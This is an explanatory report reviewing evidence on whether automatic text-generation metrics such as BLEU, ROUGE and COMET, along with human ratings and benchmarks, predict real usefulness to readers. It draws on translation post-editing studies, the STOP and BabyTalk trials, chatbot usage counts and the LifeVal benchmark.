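*An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) compared metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE with human judgements of weather forecasts that computers had generated from data. The metrics gave some indication of how well the forecasts were written, though the researchers would have liked stronger evidence for this. The metrics were not a useful guide to the quality of the content.

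A forecast that gives the wind direction as north instead of south loses only a few points because just one word is wrong, as in the false sentence about the drug.

In WebNLG, a widely used benchmark, systems turn facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into text. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) measured how well metrics agreed with human ratings of WebNLG texts, once using system averages and once using individual texts. The two analyses gave inconsistent results, so a developer who reads that a metric "correlates with human judgement" on such data needs to know which analysis the claim refers to.

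*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings, taken from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for diagnosing problems in translation systems during development, but that the evidence did not support using it outside translation, on individual texts, or to test scientific hypotheses. The review also shows that BLEU's agreement with human ratings changed from year to year, although the formula stayed almost the same. Mathur and colleagues suggest that agreement was low between 2006 and 2012 because strong rule-based systems were still competing and tended to get low BLEU scores, as Systran had, and that it rose once statistical systems had overtaken them.

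How well a metric matches human ratings therefore depends on the systems available when researchers tested it. The results may not apply to a new kind of system, and they did not when new summarization systems arrived.

### Summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 models. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The Kendall's τ between the models' average ROUGE-1 scores and the experts' ratings was 0.25 for coherence and 0.53 for consistency. Ignoring ties, ROUGE-1 put about five in eight pairs of models in the same order as the experts for coherence, and about three in four for consistency. The ROUGE-1 scores used eleven reference summaries per article, whereas a benchmark normally has one.

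In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) had people check how much of the reference summary's content appeared in each output from 25 recent high-scoring systems. Conclusions drawn from older systems and datasets about which metrics work best did not always hold for the newer ones. These ratings, like ROUGE, compare the output with the reference, so they favor ROUGE more than readers' overall opinions would.

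Both of these samples contain systems that are far apart in quality. Deutsch and colleagues looked at pairs of systems separated by the small ROUGE differences that papers commonly report, and their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement for those pairs was close to zero. The estimate is imprecise, and they called for more human ratings, but it is the most direct evidence on the product team's two-point gain. If the estimate is right, a typical published improvement in ROUGE is almost no help in predicting which summaries people would rate higher.

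Agreement got worse with newer training methods. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, some by imitating human-written summaries and some with RLHF. Given two summaries from the imitation-trained models, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the RLHF model, this fell to about 50%, the same as chance. People also preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. Judging summaries by ROUGE means assuming that they improve as they get closer to the reference, which can't hold once people prefer the system's summaries to the references.

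In the comparison by Goyal and colleagues, people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of specialised models, even though GPT-3's had lower ROUGE scores. The specialised models had trained on thousands of articles from the same collections as the test, and had learned the style of the reference summaries. In CNN/DailyMail, the references are the short highlights that the news sites printed with their stories. A model that writes in that style gains ROUGE points whether or not anyone wants a summary in the form of highlights.

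In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested ten language models and also found that the references in standard datasets were poor enough to distort both the metrics and earlier comparisons with human writing. They hired freelance writers to produce better summaries, and raters judged the best models' summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'. Instruction tuning affected summary quality more than model size did.

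ROUGE is most misleading when the product team changes from a specialised summariser to a general language model, since users may prefer the new summaries even if the score goes down. If both models are general assistants, a two-point lead may only mean that one writes more like a news site's highlights. The human ratings in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, which covers 30 languages and includes open-ended writing as well as summarising, also showed limits in automatic evaluation beyond ROUGE.

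### When a metric is good enough

Metrics are still cheap enough for a developer to run after every change to a system, and nobody could collect millions of human judgements at that pace. They are also more consistent than people. BLEU always gives the same output the same score. Tencent's LLM judge does vary, but when it scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation was only 3.3 points, about a fifth of the spread among the human annotators. A consistent metric can still be inaccurate, for example if it always overrates long answers.

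Metrics are also fairly dependable when the true difference between systems is large. In Microsoft's 2021 data, raters could reliably tell the two systems apart in 1,717 of the 3,344 pairs, and COMET agreed with them on which system was better in 96.5% of those. But a developer only knows which pairs these are after paying for the ratings.

A developer can test beforehand whether the difference in metric scores is statistically significant and ignore it if it isn't. This raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 95.1%, and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But it also misses some real improvements. Raters could tell the systems apart in 27.4% of the pairs that the test on BLEU dismissed, and in 17.3% of those that the test on COMET dismissed.

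Learned metrics strengthen the evidence that automatic scores agree with human ratings, but their advantage may not last. In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues recommended CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference, as the main metric for translation because it had the highest accuracy in their data. A year later it scored 0.526 at the system level in WMT's contest, while a control metric that predicts quality from the original text alone scored 0.509. Kocmi and colleagues had also warned against judging a system by a metric that was used in its training or built on the same model. Buyers often can't tell whether either applies to a supplier's system.

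Metrics are therefore easiest to defend when a developer compares successive versions of one system, keeps the metric out of training, and acts only on clear differences. A buyer comparing two companies' models meets few of these conditions. The buyer would get better evidence from asking colleagues to compare a few hundred outputs, without knowing which model wrote them, than from a small lead in ROUGE.

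### Raters are not users

Every study described here treats human ratings as the correct answer, but these ratings are also a form of intrinsic evaluation. Microsoft's raters scored isolated sentences that they had no use for. One of WMT's rating schemes deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major error, so five clumsy phrases count the same as one serious mistake. Someone who misses a flight because of a mistranslated departure time would weigh them differently. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that raters using the plain scale from 0 to 100 can't mark an error as critical and can only give the sentence a low score.

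Learned metrics also have this limitation, since their developers train them on such ratings. A metric with a correlation of 1 would perfectly predict the ratings, including those where raters overlooked a problem.

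## Do better-scoring texts help the people who read or edit them?

Long before chat assistants existed, researchers ran experiments with people who had to use a computer's text rather than just score it, such as editors who had to correct it and nurses who had to decide what to do after reading it. Each system did a single job. Many of these experiments test whether the text is useful at all by comparing it with an alternative, such as the full document or a graph. The product team wants to know whether users would get more out of a slightly better text, but only a few experiments compare texts of different quality.

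### Where better scores or shorter texts saved time

Translation offers the clearest case of a gain that reached users. Many professional translators post-edit, meaning they correct a machine's draft. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) timed professional English–Spanish translators as they corrected drafts from engines with different BLEU scores. For each extra BLEU point, the translators spent 0.16 seconds less per word, or about 3–4% less editing time.

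For a document of 1,000 words and a gain of two points, the saving is

$$0.16 \times 1000 \times 2 = 320 \text{ seconds}$$

or just over five minutes. If 0.16 seconds is 3–4% of the time per word, the whole job takes somewhere between 67 and 89 minutes. Someone who edits 5,000 words a day would save about 27 minutes, which most employers would be glad to have.

This is probably a best case for BLEU. The engines all used the phrase-based statistical method of the time, and the researchers had deliberately lowered the quality of some, so the BLEU comparison was between systems that worked alike. Their drafts also needed a lot of correction. When a draft is nearly right, an editor spends much of the time reading and checking it, which a better draft may not shorten. Post-editors also differ greatly in speed, so an agency could easily miss a time saving of this size among a handful of staff.

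Post-editors can check a draft translation against the original text, and people who edit without the original produce worse translations. A poor draft therefore mostly slows the editor down. Having the original did not fully make up for poor drafts, though, since drafts from the engine with the lowest BLEU score also led to the worst finished translations.

Even fairly crude summaries can save readers much time. In SUMMAC, a late-1990s evaluation under the US government's TIPSTER programme, analysts judged whether news articles were relevant to a topic, using either the full text or a computer-generated summary. Mani, House and colleagues (1999) report that summaries as short as 17% of the full text nearly halved the time per decision, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* reports time savings of 50% for this task and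 40% for sorting articles into categories.

The analysts did about equally well with summaries from most of the competing systems. If a summariser from the 1990s already lets people sort articles almost as accurately as the full text does, a better one can't improve their accuracy much. It could still save time by being shorter or easier to read, but ROUGE doesn't measure either.

### The same summaries in different tasks

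*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) tested newer summarisers on three tasks: answering questions about a news article, choosing topic labels for it, and rating how similar two articles were. Twenty graduate students worked from the articles, human-written summaries, or summaries that eight systems had produced and the researchers had cut to similar lengths. No student saw two versions of the same article for a task. In the table, the figures for questions and labels are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers, and those for similarity are rank correlations with the correct ratings.

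| Task | Full article | Worst system | Best system | System's correlation with ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Choosing labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Rating similarity | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

ROUGE was a good guide to which summariser helped readers more in answering questions. This makes sense, because a summary that shares more words with the reference tends to contain more of the names, dates and figures that people get asked about. But even readers given the best system's summaries did far worse than those given the full article. With summaries, the students took about 88 seconds instead of 212 and scored less than half as well on average. Whether the time saved is worth the lower score depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. The experiment's website also blocked text search, so other people could probably find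 an answer in the full article faster than these students did.

Choosing labels took 30 seconds instead of 73, with no loss of accuracy on average. The systems were less than three points apart on this task, so there were few differences for ROUGE to predict. The systems differed a good deal when students rated similarity, but ROUGE still predicted the results poorly. The students had to consider tone and style as well as the events, and counting shared words captures little of this.

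All of these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight systems. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.57 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.91 and −0.24 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.56. ROUGE may therefore predict success in choosing labels better than it appears to here, and the difference between the tasks could be partly chance.

GPT-3's summaries ranked second to last when used to answer questions but near the top when used to choose labels. In one example from Pu and colleagues, GPT-3 gave the gist of a story about a missing man in one sentence but left out his name, his age and the dates, which models trained on news summaries included. A reader who wants the gist may well be right to prefer GPT-3's summaries, as people did in the comparison by Goyal and colleagues, but someone who needs a date would be better off with the less popular summaries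 from the models trained on news.

The researchers' choice of questions also made a large difference. They wrote one set from the human reference summaries and another from the full articles. On the first set, readers of the reference summaries scored 0.75 and readers of the full articles only 0.51, although the articles contained more information. Some answers that were correct according to the article counted as wrong because they weren't in the reference. On the second set, the reference summaries dropped to 0.37, slightly below the best system. A test with real readers can therefore have the same bias towards a reference as ROUGE. The correlation of 0.91 is from the second set, so this bias doesn't explain it. (On the first set it was 0.98.)

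### When the text is not the bottleneck

In the STOP project at the University of Aberdeen, a computer program wrote letters encouraging smokers to quit. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire, and the program used rules that experts had helped devise to choose what the letter covered, such as the smoker's own reasons for stopping. *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial that randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, a fixed letter, or only a note thanking them for taking part. The fixed letter was essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire, with some tidying up by hand.

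After six months, saliva tests confirmed that 3.5% of the people who received tailored letters had stopped smoking, compared with 4.4% of those who received the fixed letter and 2.6% of those who received neither. The difference between the tailored and fixed letters is −0.9 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.0, so tailoring might have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. The tailored group happened to include more heavy smokers, who find it harder to quit, but the researchers adjusted for this and still found no advantage for the tailored letters.

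The program would have looked like a success on weaker measures, such as whether people remembered or kept their letters. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, found that 64% of people remembered getting the tailored letter and 29% had kept it, compared with 46% and 19% for the non-tailored letter. About a fifth of those who had received neither letter also said they remembered one about quitting, so memory wasn't a very reliable measure. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found their letters.

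Reiter and colleagues considered several explanations. One is that hearing from the doctor matters more than the letter's content. A brief conversation with a doctor gets about 2% of smokers to quit, and the fixed letter had already added 1.8 points, so tailoring may have had almost no room to improve on it. Another is that a multiple-choice questionnaire collects too little information. In a pilot study, a single mother said that an earlier attempt had failed because of the stress of her child's tantrum, which no tick box would have recorded. If either explanation is right, making the letters read better would not have helped.

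They also thought the program might have chosen the wrong content. It followed a standard theory of how people quit and put practical tips in only about a third of its letters, whereas everyone who got the fixed letter got the tips. The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit for particular groups. Among people who wanted to quit but weren't planning to, the success rate was 60% higher with tailored letters, though so few of them quit that the difference could be due to chance. Doctors could clearly see from the result which letter to send, but the developers couldn't work out from it which of these problems to fix.

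### Leaving out what the reader needs

The BabyTalk project, also at Aberdeen, tested texts that hospital staff used to make decisions. Its BT-45 program turned about 45 minutes of sensor readings and medical records from a neonatal intensive care unit into a summary of several paragraphs. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 35 doctors and nurses each considered 24 cases, eight presented as BT-45 texts, eight as texts by human experts and eight as graphs. They had three minutes per case to choose from 18 possible actions, and their score was the proportion of appropriate actions they chose minus the proportion of inappropriate ones.

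The average score was 0.39 with the human texts, 0.34 with BT-45's texts and 0.33 with the graphs that staff normally use. BT-45's texts were therefore about as useful as the graphs, but better texts could have helped more.

Most of the gap came from a few kinds of case. When the baby needed help with breathing, for example, staff did about as well with BT-45's texts as with the human ones, but when the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment, they scored 0.22 with BT-45's texts and 0.59 with the human ones. The program selected events by medical importance and tended to leave out readings it had classified as sensor faults. This is usually sensible, but in these cases staff needed to know about the fault.

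One BT-45 text stated that a baby's blood oxygen had suddenly decreased to 8.1 and then that it had suddenly decreased to 9.3. In between, the reading had shot up to 19, which BT-45 correctly treated as false and left out. Staff complained that the text made no sense, even though each sentence matched the data.

The researchers also tested whether BT-45 did better when its texts resembled the human ones. For each case, they measured how much the events mentioned in the two texts overlapped. This measure is similar to ROUGE but ignores wording. The overlap averaged only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and greater overlap was not associated with a significantly smaller gap in decision scores.

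In *Text content and task performance*, Gatt and Portet (2009) tried other measures of content. They expected staff to make better decisions with texts that mentioned more events, or more events related to the right actions. But BT-45 texts with more events went with worse decisions (a correlation of −0.47), and relevance was almost unrelated to decision quality (−0.10). Cases with more events are probably also harder to judge, so this doesn't show that adding information does harm. The study had only 24 cases, and the measures ignored how the text connected events, which BT-45 did badly. Still, a developer who had used any of these measures to improve the program could have raised its score without helping the staff.

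### When one error ruins the result

A small mistranslation can defeat the purpose of a whole sentence. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone asking in Chinese whether there is Jamaican food in Cambridge. In the machine translation, the question becomes whether Cambridge has "a good meal in Jamaica", and a restaurant-finding program then treats Jamaica as the location.

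The researchers tested whether metrics could detect errors like this. They translated requests, questions and passages into English and passed the translations to programs that looked up flights, answered questions about a text or kept track of what a customer wanted. They used only items that the program handled correctly in the original English, so any failure came from the translation. They chose a cut-off for each of nine metrics, treated translations that scored below it as bad, and checked whether those translations had caused the failures.

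They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the metric classifies every translation correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Across 39 language pairs, the best averages were 0.23 for flights, 0.14 for questions and 0.26 for customer requests. If half of the translations had caused failures and the metric made both kinds of mistake equally often, 0.26 would mean classifying 63% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Learned metrics had no consistent advantage over simpler ones such as chrF, which was the best single metric for flights.

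This result applies to individual translations, so the same metrics may still show which of two engines causes fewer failures overall. The test also involved no people. A human waiter would probably have understood the question about Jamaican food or asked what the customer meant, but these programs had only the translation to work from. People are in much the same position when they can't read the original language and have no other way to check the translation.

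In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) tested whether translations keep it clear who or what a text refers to, using a task that involves counting the people or things mentioned. Even strong systems were inconsistent, and high scores for translation quality did not reliably predict success on the task. The researchers also translated messages between players in Welfare Diplomacy, a negotiation game, and found that translation failures made it harder for the players to coordinate.

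### Why there are so few of these studies

For *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2025), Ehud Reiter, who worked on both STOP and BabyTalk, surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers. He estimated that perhaps 0.1% of the archive's papers evaluate a system's effects in real use. Most of those covered the effects only briefly and concentrated on metrics. Evaluating real-world impact is a stricter standard than extrinsic evaluation. The STOP trial meets it, because smokers received real letters and some of them quit, but the experiments with summaries and BT-45 don't, because nobody acted on the answers.

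One reason is cost. The STOP trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or £30 per smoker, mostly for staff. It had to be large because so few people quit smoking, whichever letter they get. Earlier experiments on whether computer-written text helped people with a task had used 10 to 30 participants.

Small improvements are especially expensive to test. Suppose a translation agency wants to confirm that a two-point BLEU gain cuts editing time by 7%, and that the standard deviation of editing time between translators is 30% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level, the number of translators it needs in each group is about

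$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.30^2}{0.07^2} \approx 288$$

The agency would need far fewer translators if each one worked with both engines, because differences between people would then largely cancel out. Even so, it could calculate BLEU for both engines in minutes.

Researchers also need access to the right people. The STOP team wanted representative smokers, not students and acquaintances, so they recruited through general practices, writing to 7,427 patients to get 2,553 participants. Medical trials also need ethical approval, which the STOP team obtained from a regional committee. BabyTalk's experiment avoided some of the risk by using recorded data away from the ward. A misleading summary therefore could not affect a baby's treatment, but the experiment could not measure any effect on treatment.

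*NLG Evaluation* (2026) mentions several cheaper designs, including before-and-after comparisons and A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. It expresses the hope that many more researchers will measure real-world impact by 2036, though most will probably still use simpler methods.

A trial may also produce disappointing results, which AI researchers seldom publish. *Lessons from a failure*, a later paper on STOP, contrasts this with medicine, where papers reporting such results are much more common. If developers tend not to report systems that failed to help anyone, the published studies will make the average system look more useful than it is.

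## What people ask assistants to do, compared with what benchmarks test

Each system in those experiments did a single job, so researchers knew what to test. But one person might ask a chat assistant for a birthday poem, help with a tax form and a recipe for leftover rice. If the product team's new model is better only at summarising, that person gains nothing. How many users would gain depends on what they ask for. The evidence on that comes mostly from counts of logged requests, and each count covers a different group of people.

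### OpenAI's count from 2022

Some months before ChatGPT's release, Ouyang and colleagues published a breakdown of requests that OpenAI's customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT. Contractors sorted the requests into ten categories.

| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
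| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming together made up 56.8% of requests. Generation means writing something new, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Closed questions are about a text the customer supplies, while open questions rely on what the model learned in training. Requests for summaries did not necessarily involve news.

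These requests came from the Playground, a web page where customers could type to a model directly. OpenAI used no data from the products that customers had built on its API. It removed requests that shared a long opening with another one, and kept at most 200 from each customer. This filtering makes sense for training data, but it removes repetitive work, such as putting the same summarising instruction in front of thousands of product reviews. Summarising may therefore have made up more than 4.2% of OpenAI's total traffic.

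Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public NLP datasets don't reflect how people used their models, and they trained models on such datasets to test this.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

The most detailed count of what people ask a mass-market assistant to do is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues published through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in 2025. According to Grounding Page, the researchers drew a uniform sample of about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and July 2025, ran the messages through a privacy filter, and sorted them with five automated classifiers. They checked the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

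Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and workout plans, made up around 29%, according to the United Nations University. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% over the period, while writing fell from 36% and averaged about 28%. Programming made up a relatively small share.

The share of messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% to more than 70%. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that writing was the most common work-related use, at 40% of those requests. A benchmark that matched the mix of requests in early 2024 would therefore have been out of date a year later, and it would never have suited office workers and everyone else equally well.

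The study covers only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), as eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) points out. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account and people who use another company's assistant or a product built on OpenAI's API. The product team's users could well be in one of these groups, and its own logs would be a better guide to what they want.

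The Anthropic Economic Index, last updated in June 2026, records how people use Claude across every US state and hundreds of occupations. It distinguishes people who work through a task with Claude from those who hand the task over. An early Index dataset matched more than four million requests to entries in O\*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) found that the 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of this use. The rest was spread over almost 35,000 tasks, far too many for a benchmark to test one by one. O\*NET describes only paid work, so this dataset is a poor guide to the personal requests that dominate ChatGPT use.

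How often people ask for something is also an imperfect guide to how much it matters to them. In November 2026 Anthropic released a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used its products for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions. When asked what was important to their results, the scientists Anthropic surveyed gave more weight to coming up with ideas and gathering data. A model that improved only at data analysis would help with the most frequent request but might not help with the harder part of the work.

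### The benchmarks that developers report

Miller and Tang also compared what people use assistants for with the benchmarks in developers' announcements. They used a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers to pick out the tasks on which ChatGPT seemed likely to save the most time. They grouped these tasks into six capabilities: summarisation, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generation and information retrieval. They then assigned the 100 most common Claude tasks to the same six capabilities.

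A review of release notes and technical specifications from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, listed 19 benchmarks. Ten test mathematics or programming, and six consist of exam or factual questions. Of the other three, two involve long texts, and one, Chatbot Arena, collects preference votes. Mathematics and programming are therefore heavily over-represented compared with what people ask ChatGPT.

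The researchers judged each benchmark on whether it resembled a natural exchange, had a clear standard of correctness, rewarded clear writing, covered a broad range of content, and reflected the time or effort a user saves. They found suitable benchmarks for only four of the six capabilities. Of the five criteria, saved time or effort is closest to this report's definition of usefulness, and the researchers say it is often overlooked.

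The matching relied heavily on the judgement of Miller and Tang, who invented the example requests, and it covered only work tasks. Other researchers might have matched three capabilities or five. The list of benchmarks is easier to check, and it is lopsided however one draws the categories. This imbalance would matter less if a single general ability explained most scores, which Miller and Tang did not test.

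### Differences that reweighting can't fix

Reweighting a benchmark can correct its mix of tasks, but many real requests differ from test items in ways that would remain afterwards.

One of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The prompt has no reference answer, and a model could give five good ideas that are all different from a careers adviser's five. An LLM judge wouldn't need a reference answer, but it would need some standard for what makes an idea good.

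Whether an answer is useful can depend on facts the request leaves out. When someone asks for career ideas, retraining as a nurse may be excellent advice for a bored 28-year-old with savings, but useless to a 61-year-old who is mostly tired of a new manager. Test items normally include everything needed to answer them. The best response to a real request may be a question, such as what the person used to enjoy about their job, but that would score zero under a rule that requires five ideas.

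A person who asks an assistant for ideas may then reject three of them and ask for more detail about another. Researchers can record this conversation, but they can't test a new model by replaying it, because the user's second message was a reaction to the old model's ideas. The user would have written something else in response to different ideas. To test the new model over several turns, researchers need either live users or a program that imitates them.

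Users also set their own criteria and often change them as they go. In about a tenth of ChatGPT messages, users ask it to edit or comment on text they supply. One user might want a complaint to a landlord to sound less angry, while another might want the same complaint to frighten the landlord. A rater who sees only the two edited letters can't tell which one meets its user's request.

Even the user sometimes can't tell right away whether an answer helped. Career advice may take years to prove useful, but a benchmark has to score it when the test is run.

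Some newer benchmarks reproduce part of what people ask assistants to do. WildBench, for example, takes its items from real conversations. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) sets everyday tasks that run for weeks and include constraints that the user never states. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models tested, had average scores ranging from 21.8 on organising a team event to 51.1 on shopping. Results also varied when the same model repeated the same task. Across all the models, renting a home was among the hardest of the ten areas.

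### A news article and a lease

Compare an invented item in the style of CNN/DailyMail with an invented request from someone who is about to rent a flat.

| | Test item | Real request |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A 600-word article on a council that has raised parking fees | A 14-page lease |
| Instruction | Summarise the article | Summarise the lease, because "I might have to move for work in spring and I'm scared of losing my deposit" |
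| Reference | Two highlights from the news site: the fee is now £3 an hour, and shopkeepers object | None |
| What the reader does next | The test doesn't involve a reader | Signs, negotiates or looks for another flat |
| When an error shows | When the program scores the summary, if at all | Perhaps in spring, when the landlord keeps the deposit |

A benchmark designer could turn the lease into a test item by paying a lawyer for a reference summary. Suppose the lawyer includes the sentence "The lease runs for twelve months at £900 a month with a £1,200 deposit." One model writes "The lease runs for one year at £900 a month with a £1,200 deposit." Both sentences have 14 words, of which 12 match, so its ROUGE-1 is

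$$\frac{12}{14} = 85.7\%$$

Another model writes "You can leave after six months if you give two months' notice in writing." This sentence also has 14 words, but only "months" matches, so its ROUGE-1 is 7.1. The tenant probably already knew the rent and asked because they might move.

Even if the designer replaces the lawyer's sentence with this better one, a third model could write "You can leave after two months if you give six months' notice in writing." This has the same words as the better sentence in a different order, so ROUGE-1 is 100. ROUGE-2 only drops to 84.6, because 11 of the 13 pairs of neighbouring words still match. A tenant who relied on this sentence would get both the earliest leaving date and the notice period wrong.

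Even with the better reference, ROUGE would miss:

- whether the summary deals with moving out early and with the deposit
- whether the dates and sums are right
- whether it mentions a fee for leaving early, which the tenant didn't know to ask about
- whether someone without legal training can follow it
- whether it warns that local law may override a clause
- whether the assistant asks if the tenant has already signed, since after that there is much less to negotiate
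- whether the tenant gets the deposit back

A careful rater or an LLM judge with a checklist could catch most of these, but someone would first have to write the checklist for this tenant. Only the tenant will find out what happens to the deposit.

### How much real use resembles the classic tasks

People ask assistants to edit, translate, summarise and answer factual questions, and NLP researchers have been building tests for these tasks for decades, so the mismatch between requests and benchmarks is easy to overstate. If these tasks make up most of what assistants do, gains on the classic benchmarks should reach most users.

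In OpenAI's 2022 count of requests, summarisation, classification, closed questions and extraction made up 12.2%. Adding open questions and rewriting brings the total for classic NLP tasks to 31.2%. Generation, brainstorming and chat, for which a reference answer makes little sense, made up 65.2%.

Classic tasks may cover more of ChatGPT's use. Seeking information had reached about 24% of messages by the end of the study, and editing or commenting on supplied text averaged 10.6%, for a total of roughly 35% before adding translations and summaries. If every writing request counted as a classic task, including emails and stories written from scratch, the total would be around 52%. A reasonable range is therefore between a third and a half.

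Even this range may be generous, since two requests can have the same topic and still need different tests. UNU's examples of seeking information include asking what to look for in a health plan, a question with no single correct answer. The answers to other questions soon change. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of shopping, food, gaming and DIY requests, tested ten leading models with web search and found them prone to making up key facts such as prices. Because a correct price can quickly go out of date, its graders check each response against the web pages the model retrieved.

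The classic tasks are still relevant, especially translation and questions with a stable answer. But the benchmark in question for the product team tests only news summarisation. Few requests are for summaries, and some of those probably involve leases, meeting notes and lecture slides rather than news.

### LifeVal

Chat logs record only what people already think to ask. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) argue in *LifeVal* that people take time to adopt new capabilities, so a benchmark built from logs would miss valuable tasks that few people give to assistants yet. They work at OpenAI, which announced the benchmark in November 2026 as a measure of how well AI helps with everyday tasks, from finding childcare to handling government paperwork.

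The researchers began with data on how people spend their time, from the American Time Use Survey and a database of similar surveys from 25 countries. But the time an activity takes turned out to be a poor guide to how valuable help with it would be. People spend a third of their lives asleep, which an assistant can't do for them, while choosing health insurance takes little time and has large consequences. The researchers therefore asked people in the United States to imagine a perfect digital assistant and name the most they would have paid in 2025 for its help with each activity.

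The announcement reported 3,995 respondents, but the paper reports 3,837, and the estimates use only the 1,826 who passed every comprehension and attention check. Each of these respondents priced up to 30 activities. The averages for all activities add up to about $6,360 per person per year, or roughly $1.7 trillion for the country. Household activities and services were worth the most ($505 billion), followed by caring for others ($329 billion).

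The average person probably wouldn't pay the total of more than $500 a month. Nobody in the survey had to price the whole package, and someone who would pay $100 for help with any one of twenty chores may not have $2,000 to spend on all of them. The ranking of the activities may be more reliable than the total, since it was moderately correlated with outside measures such as household spending and wages (an R² of about 0.4).

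OpenAI recruited people to write tasks that they had done themselves several times and whose results they had lived with for more than a year. Each writer supplied a request, relevant files, their own ChatGPT history with identifying details removed, and a rubric (a list of criteria with points). The model then works for up to eight hours with simulated websites and accounts. GPT-5.6 grades the result, partly by checking what has changed in those accounts, so a false report of having sent a form earns no credit.

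This design answers several of the objections to ordinary test items. The person with the need sets the criteria, knows how such tasks turn out, and provides the background. But that person makes a single request without steering the model, and nobody uses the result to make a real decision, such as where to send a child to kindergarten. LifeVal is therefore still an intrinsic evaluation, although it evaluates finished errands and not just text.

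Scores on LifeVal fell substantially when the researchers removed the extra context that writers had supplied for a task, and about as much when the same facts appeared only in old conversations. Models met 55.8% of the criteria that depended only on the extra context, and 33.3% of those that depended only on past conversations. Real users seldom write out their circumstances in full, so an assistant would probably do worse for them than for LifeVal's writers.

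A post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), lists the scores extracted from the charts in OpenAI's announcement. They are averages over 169 tasks, and the changes in score were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Released | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% | +23.8 |
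| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% | +2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% | +0.6 |

The rubric gives partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 80.6% doesn't mean that it completed four in five tasks. An assistant that fills in nine tenths of a benefits application but doesn't submit it could earn most of the points, even though the user would get no benefits.

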